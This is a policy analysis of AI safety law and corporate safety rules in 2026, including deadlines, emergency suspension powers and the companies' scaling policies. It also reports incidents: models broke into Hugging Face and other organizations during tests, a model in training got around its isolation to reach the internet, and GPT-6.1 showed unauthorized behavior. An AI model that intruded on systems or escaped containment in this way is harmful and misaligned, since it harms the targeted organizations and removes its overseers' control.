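The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover every frontier developer regardless of revenue, and because it includes internal use, it could have been applied to the models behind the Hugging Face breach. An order would normally extend to models derived from the dangerous one, so a company couldn't avoid the order by slightly retraining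 the model and renaming it.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, five days remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary doesn't issue one by then, the provisional order lapses. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, and it allows a final order only while a provisional one is in effect. A delay of less than a week could therefore leave the government unable to stop that model until new evidence appeared.

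A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. This sensibly protects companies, because officials can't forget about an order and leave a harmless model suspended for years. Developers can also ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Developers can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but it stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

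The bill does explicitly weigh safety against benefits in one place. Government-licensed private organizations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The FRONTIER Act defines that level as the one at which a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh the risk, but doesn't say whether those benefits include the developer's revenue.

The test is weak even without the revenue. In the earlier example, the model's expected harm was $5 billion and a 90-day delay cost its users $2.5 billion. At that rate, the model would bring users about $10 billion in a year, so it would pass. It would still pass if the developer could remove more than half of the risk at no cost, because the test compares total benefit with total risk and leaves out the cost of further precautions.

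The bill also lets officials raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine who is covered. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

The five American texts whose terms on timing are public all treat official silence in the same way.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Can officials stop the model? | If officials do nothing in time |
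|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect, but voluntary | No | The developer may release it |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | No | The developer may release it without penalty |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | Yes, through the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Yes, after a serious incident | The model stays in use |
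| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Yes, by emergency order | The order lapses |

Any of these bills that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety rules but consider their scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, joins the House Democratic leadership in January. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but its sponsors may disagree about state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, circulated an outline that would preserve stricter state laws.

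### A British power to halt deployment

British officials currently have less power than the American bills would grant. In September, a parliamentary committee found that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of one that poses an unacceptable risk, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

On November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended creating a new AI regulator. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service whose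 risks nobody could control. Developers would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access.

The committee would also have ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide which risks society should accept, while the institute supplied the technical evidence and the regulator enforced the limits. This division is useful because a regulator that refused a profitable release could point to a limit that elected politicians had set. Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different thresholds and judge their own compliance.

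The report's main economic argument, reflected in its title, is that safeguards help growth because people won't adopt AI they don't trust. That is probably right about failures customers can see. But it doesn't apply to a popular model with a hidden danger, because customers will trust it until something goes wrong. For such a model, the regulator would have to rely on the limits ministers had set.

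The committee's summary doesn't set a review period or a default, so a bill would have to supply both. A British refusal also wouldn't do much about a foreign attacker, since most leading models come from the United States and China. The government has so far committed to less than the committee wants. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on December 1, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. He wants an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

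### What deadlines did to drug approval

The best evidence about review deadlines comes from the FDA. By the late 1980s, both patients' groups and drug companies were complaining that its reviews were too slow. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to decide most applications by a target date. Reviews became much faster. If the FDA misses its date, the drug still stays off the market, so this deadline is weaker than the ones in the AI bills. The pressure to meet it comes from companies and from Congress, which has to renew the fees every five years.

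Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadline. In the original paper, drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning (the FDA's most serious kind), compared with drugs approved at other times. The withdrawal figure was very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and the data were compatible with anything from 1.3 to 28 times the odds.

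The FDA disputed the result, and its staff identified errors in the data. Carpenter and his colleagues published a correction a few months later but maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. The original ratios are therefore not reliable measurements. In a 2012 paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and a different group of co-authors again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review.

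Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often and cause more problems later, whatever the reviewers do. Neither study could assign drugs to deadlines at random, so neither can rule this out. Deadlines probably do some harm in the difficult cases, but how much is uncertain.

An AI deadline would probably do more damage than the FDA's. A drug reviewer normally has six months to a year and works from clinical trials that follow established methods. The American AI Security Act allows 30 to 60 days for tests that people are still inventing. If an AI reviewer runs out of time, the model goes on sale, whereas an FDA reviewer can refuse approval and ask for more data, which leaves patients no less safe than before.

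### Can a slow agency destroy a firm?

Without a deadline, an agency can block a model's release by never answering. A company with one product and a year's cash could go bankrupt while officials deliberated, without receiving a decision it could challenge. Officials seldom get blamed for delays, so they have little reason to hurry. A government that disliked a particular company could also delay its decision on purpose, which Anthropic has good reason to fear because it has been on bad terms with the Trump administration.

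These are strong arguments for a time limit, but they don't show that a model should be released when the agency misses it. That depends on how much the extra review time costs and what flaws it reveals. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay cost the developer and its users $4.5 billion, so 30 days would cost $1.5 billion. If an agency reviews 100 such models over several years and needs an extra 30 days for 20 of them, making all 20 wait costs $30 billion. Suppose five of the 20 have a serious flaw that the extra time would reveal and the developer could then repair. Waiting is worthwhile if each flaw adds more than 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, or more than 0.33 points if the law doesn't count the developer's losses.

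Models whose reviews run late are also probably flawed more often than others, because an alarming result is a common reason for needing more time. Releasing models by default when time runs out therefore lets through those that most need attention. It also rewards developers for answering questions slowly, unless the law pauses the deadline whenever they owe the agency information.

More staff would reduce the cost of waiting. If the agency could finish all but the five flawed models on time, the delay would cost $7.5 billion instead of $30 billion, and waiting would be worthwhile if each flaw added more than 0.15 points. Even a generous budget for reviewers would be small compared with these sums. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster than a new industry of private assessors could.

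Extensions should be short, and the agency should have to justify each one, perhaps by publishing a statement that names the unfinished test, the result that prompted it and the date when it expects to finish. After two extensions, a senior official would have to approve or refuse the release and give reasons. Some officials would refuse out of caution, but a company can challenge a refusal in court much more easily than it can challenge a failure to decide.

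If the agency still didn't answer, the developer should be able to ask a judge to order a decision within, say, 14 days. American courts can already compel an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, though such cases are often slow. The judge would order only a decision, not the release itself, so the developer would get an answer without the agency skipping its review. Meanwhile, the developer could keep selling its older models and, if early tests were reassuring, offer the new one to a small group of vetted customers.

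If the agency hasn't answered by the deadline, a developer should not be allowed to release a more capable model for the first time, or any model that people can download. A minor update to a model that runs on the developer's own computers could reasonably go ahead, because the developer can withdraw it within hours. Developers of downloadable models, many of them small, would object that this puts them at a disadvantage against OpenAI and Anthropic. It would, though the agency could reduce the disadvantage by reviewing their models first and charging them less. The rule should still apply to them, because they have no way to recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

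## How AI companies rank safety and revenue in their own rules

In the United States, developers don't need government approval to release a new model, so their own rules settle most conflicts between safety and revenue. Some of these rules are in corporate charters, which bind directors, and others are in safety policies, which managers can rewrite. Both kinds were tested in 2026, when models broke into other organizations' computers while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

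### The directors' duty to balance

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Under section 365 of the state's corporation law, their directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit, with no order of priority. A director meets this duty if she is informed, has no conflict of interest, and doesn't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Owning company stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

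In the earlier example, a 90-day delay would avoid $3 billion of expected harm but cost the developer $2 billion and its users $2.5 billion. Anthropic's directors could lawfully choose to delay or not.

Under section 367, only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. Anthropic's listing made this threshold much easier to meet, because 2% of the company would cost over $20 billion, while many funds hold $2 million of its stock. But a fund is at least as likely to complain about lost profit as about danger. A patient whose hospital was attacked with the help of a model could not use section 367 and would have to bring an ordinary claim for damages.

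The law mainly protects directors who want to be cautious, since investors can't easily punish them for giving up profit. Directors of an ordinary corporation have some of this protection too, because they can usually argue that avoiding a disaster is good for stockholders in the long run, but neither kind of company has to put safety first.

### OpenAI's stricter duty

OpenAI accepted a stronger rule in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met several conditions. One condition is that on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests.

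This rule changes the result in the example. The developer's $2 billion no longer counts, and the remaining $2.5 billion is less than the $3 billion of avoided harm, so the directors should order the delay. Users' losses still count because the mission is to benefit people.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards, and can halt a release, even of a profitable product, when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the terms took effect, and the foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

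Directors can still get around the rule for commercial reasons in two ways. They could classify a decision as commercial rather than as a safety issue, since a launch schedule or a cut to the testing budget might be either. They could also argue that OpenAI must keep its market position to fulfil its mission, and the terms don't clearly exclude that argument.

The courts have given little guidance. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The case therefore didn't resolve whether OpenAI had put profit ahead of its mission, or test the new duty. The attorneys general are the most likely to enforce that duty.

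Anthropic relies more on who its directors are. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, exists to serve the company's public purpose. Its trustees can choose directors who care about safety, but they don't decide on releases. Those directors have the same duty to balance competing interests as the rest of the board. If the trustees choose badly, or the founders and employees overrule them, section 365 does not require the board to put safety first.

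### Anthropic's condition about its lead

Anthropic's main safety policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer have to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

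Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued at the time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped on its own while competitors rushed ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worried that without the fixed thresholds in earlier versions, danger could grow gradually and never reach a point that forced the company to stop.

Anthropic also thinks its lead is itself useful for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then often take more interest in those practices. Amodei says this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, though he admits being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

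That is a good reason for a careful company to stay competitive, but not to make a safety promise depend on its lead. Such a promise stops applying when the race is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Amodei himself says the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a company could nearly always say that its lead was too small. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, recalls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse.

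### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have these safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

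The framework doesn't mention OpenAI's revenue. Competition comes in through section 4.3, which applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements on four conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did;
- the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
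- its safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The argument for this clause is that if attackers can download an equally dangerous model elsewhere, a safeguard protects nobody and mostly inconveniences honest users. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause was one of the main targets of criticism when OpenAI published the framework. The Decoder noted that the new version came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

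The clause might allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a competitor releases a similar model whose safeguards block 90%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 91% and still be more protective than the competitor, although nine times as many attempts on its model would succeed. It would have to claim that overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased because the attackers would have used the competitor's model anyway. That might be true of determined attackers, but it is less likely to be true of people who try whichever product they already have.

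OpenAI's clause is still better than Anthropic's condition because it depends on something a competitor has released, which outsiders can partly check, and because OpenAI can't use it quietly. A drafter who wants such a clause should copy those two features and have someone outside the company judge the effect on overall risk.

The framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without the group. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. The attorneys general's terms restrict what directors may consider, which leaves a gap because a manager makes the first decision on a release. The gap matters less if the committee sees the evidence before launch and the board is willing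 to intervene.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The pauses of 2026

AI models have broken into outside organizations during tests, before any decision about release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Nine days later, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic said that Claude had broken into three organizations. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. In September, Google disclosed that its models had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about the break-ins.

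The table lists the main decisions to hold something back that year.

| Decision | Safety finding | What the company held back | How long | Revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | Great skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | General release | February to June | Unknown |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until August 28 for one large run | Unknown, with no product withdrawn |
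| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical ability in cyberattacks | Its most advanced cyber features | From its launch on September 3, with access due to widen in stages | Unknown, but only part of the product |
| OpenAI's September halt | A model in training got onto the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Unknown, with no product withdrawn |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behavior | The whole model | From late September, and still held back on November 18 | Part of a total sales shortfall of about $1bn a month |
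| Anthropic's next model | No incident, but a wish for better security and alignment | The start of training | At least six weeks, from November to January | About $1.2bn for every $10bn a year the model would add to sales |

### OpenAI's training pauses

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for good results and often gives it tools such as a code editor. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring, cut risky work off from the internet, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

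OpenAI says this caused "great cost and delays." It gives no dollar figure but estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. A spokesperson said OpenAI wouldn't pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If so, the cost would reduce OpenAI's own profits, at least at first.

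A second failure followed on September 20, when a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get around its isolation and gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

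These pauses hurt OpenAI's research more than its sales, because customers could keep using the existing models. They show that the company would accept a delay of weeks, but they are weak evidence of whether it would withdraw a product that earned billions if safety required it.

### Astra and its successor

GPT-6 Astra came closer to that choice. On August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that it was, and OpenAI launched the model two days later. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

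OpenAI argued that it could launch Astra because the model's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to meet the company's framework. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests. Astra also complied with 8.5% of the disguised requests, which OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitors to catch.

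OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous features for a small group of testers and sold the rest of the model. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days. Sales surged, so the restriction evidently left most of the commercial value intact. However, OpenAI admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Axios, 2026).

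Separating the dangerous part of a product from the profitable part is a sensible way to reduce the conflict between safety and revenue, as long as the two stay separate. It won't work for a danger that comes with general ability, such as a model's tendency to escape control.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August it slowed Astra's development and paused work that didn't meet stricter requirements, but continued some training. It could argue that Astra wasn't officially Critical until September 1, by which time the safeguards were in place. On August 18 it had said it still had to rework the framework, and it described the safeguards in blog posts. On September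 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was still working on a framework for the evidence it would require during training. OpenAI may have met the purpose of its rule, but it judged for itself whether the new safeguards were enough, and it wanted to launch the model.

The same day, news broke that OpenAI had halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior. This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up sales of a whole model. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow releases.

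The revenue OpenAI lost by shelving GPT-6.1 is hard to estimate. At the end of November, OpenAI's sales were about $1 billion a month below its internal outlook. If GPT-6.1 would have closed that whole gap, shelving it was expensive. But GPT-6.2 hardly increased sales when OpenAI released it, so GPT-6.1 might not have either.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay was to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right about the size of that lead, the delay was a real commercial sacrifice, though Anthropic hasn't published an estimate in dollars.

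On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved.

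Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It is also holding back some new models from general release until it can better detect misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly".

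Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay had happened, since nobody else saw the original start date or will see training begin. The blogger accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products that earn money now, including updated versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, ten days before the listing.

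Investors didn't appear to mind the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the shares were up 8%, at $99, as the news came out. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain some of the rise, but it still suggests that a modest delay needn't frighten investors. That weakens the argument that a listed company can't afford one.

Others object that the delay is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term sacrifice for safety, sometimes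 doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

Another of Anthropic's measures gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces its caution. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research may continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes this as a trial and notes that Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait about 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait four to six times as long if its competitors must wait too. Part of the difference may be because the 14-day wait is an experiment, but it is still a good argument for binding rules, since it suggests that a company acting alone will be much less cautious than it thinks it should be.

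### Did the written rules cause the delays?

OpenAI's decision in August to slow development of its Astra model is the best evidence that a written rule mattered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company did so as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had defined the framework's Critical level 16 months earlier, before it knew which product would reach that level. An employee who wanted to slow down could point to that definition, and a manager who objected would have had to explain why it didn't apply.

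But the Hugging Face breach had happened only weeks before. OpenAI faced angry politicians, possible lawsuits and a planned share offering, and any of these could have led it to slow down even without a framework. In its August statement, the company gave both the breach and Astra's abilities as reasons. Outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive, or whether either would have been enough alone.

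Anthropic's record makes a simple link between written rules and behavior even less likely. In February the company weakened its promise to pause, and in November it announced a delay, although no incident had preceded it. If the written rules had determined its conduct, weakening them should have made a delay less likely. The most likely explanation is that the dangers became more obvious during the year, although the stricter original promise might have led to an even longer delay.

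Some of these decisions could also have served the companies' commercial interests. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so a delay that makes them harder to steal protects future revenue as well as the public. A company that sells to banks and hospitals also benefits from a reputation for caution. A delay is strong evidence that the company put safety above revenue only if it expected the delay to cost it money even in the long run.

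The public also sees a biased sample, because companies announce the models they hold back but seldom announce that a manager overruled a safety team and launched on schedule. Six visible delays could come from a company that nearly always puts safety first or from one that does so only when it has little to lose or the danger has become public.

A company could let outsiders learn much more from its next launch decision. Before the final safety tests, it could give an independent evaluator its planned launch date and sales forecast. Afterward, the evaluator could publish how long the launch was delayed, what the safety staff had recommended and whether the chief executive had followed their advice. The sales forecast could stay confidential for a year or two. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, so it could try this without waiting for a law.
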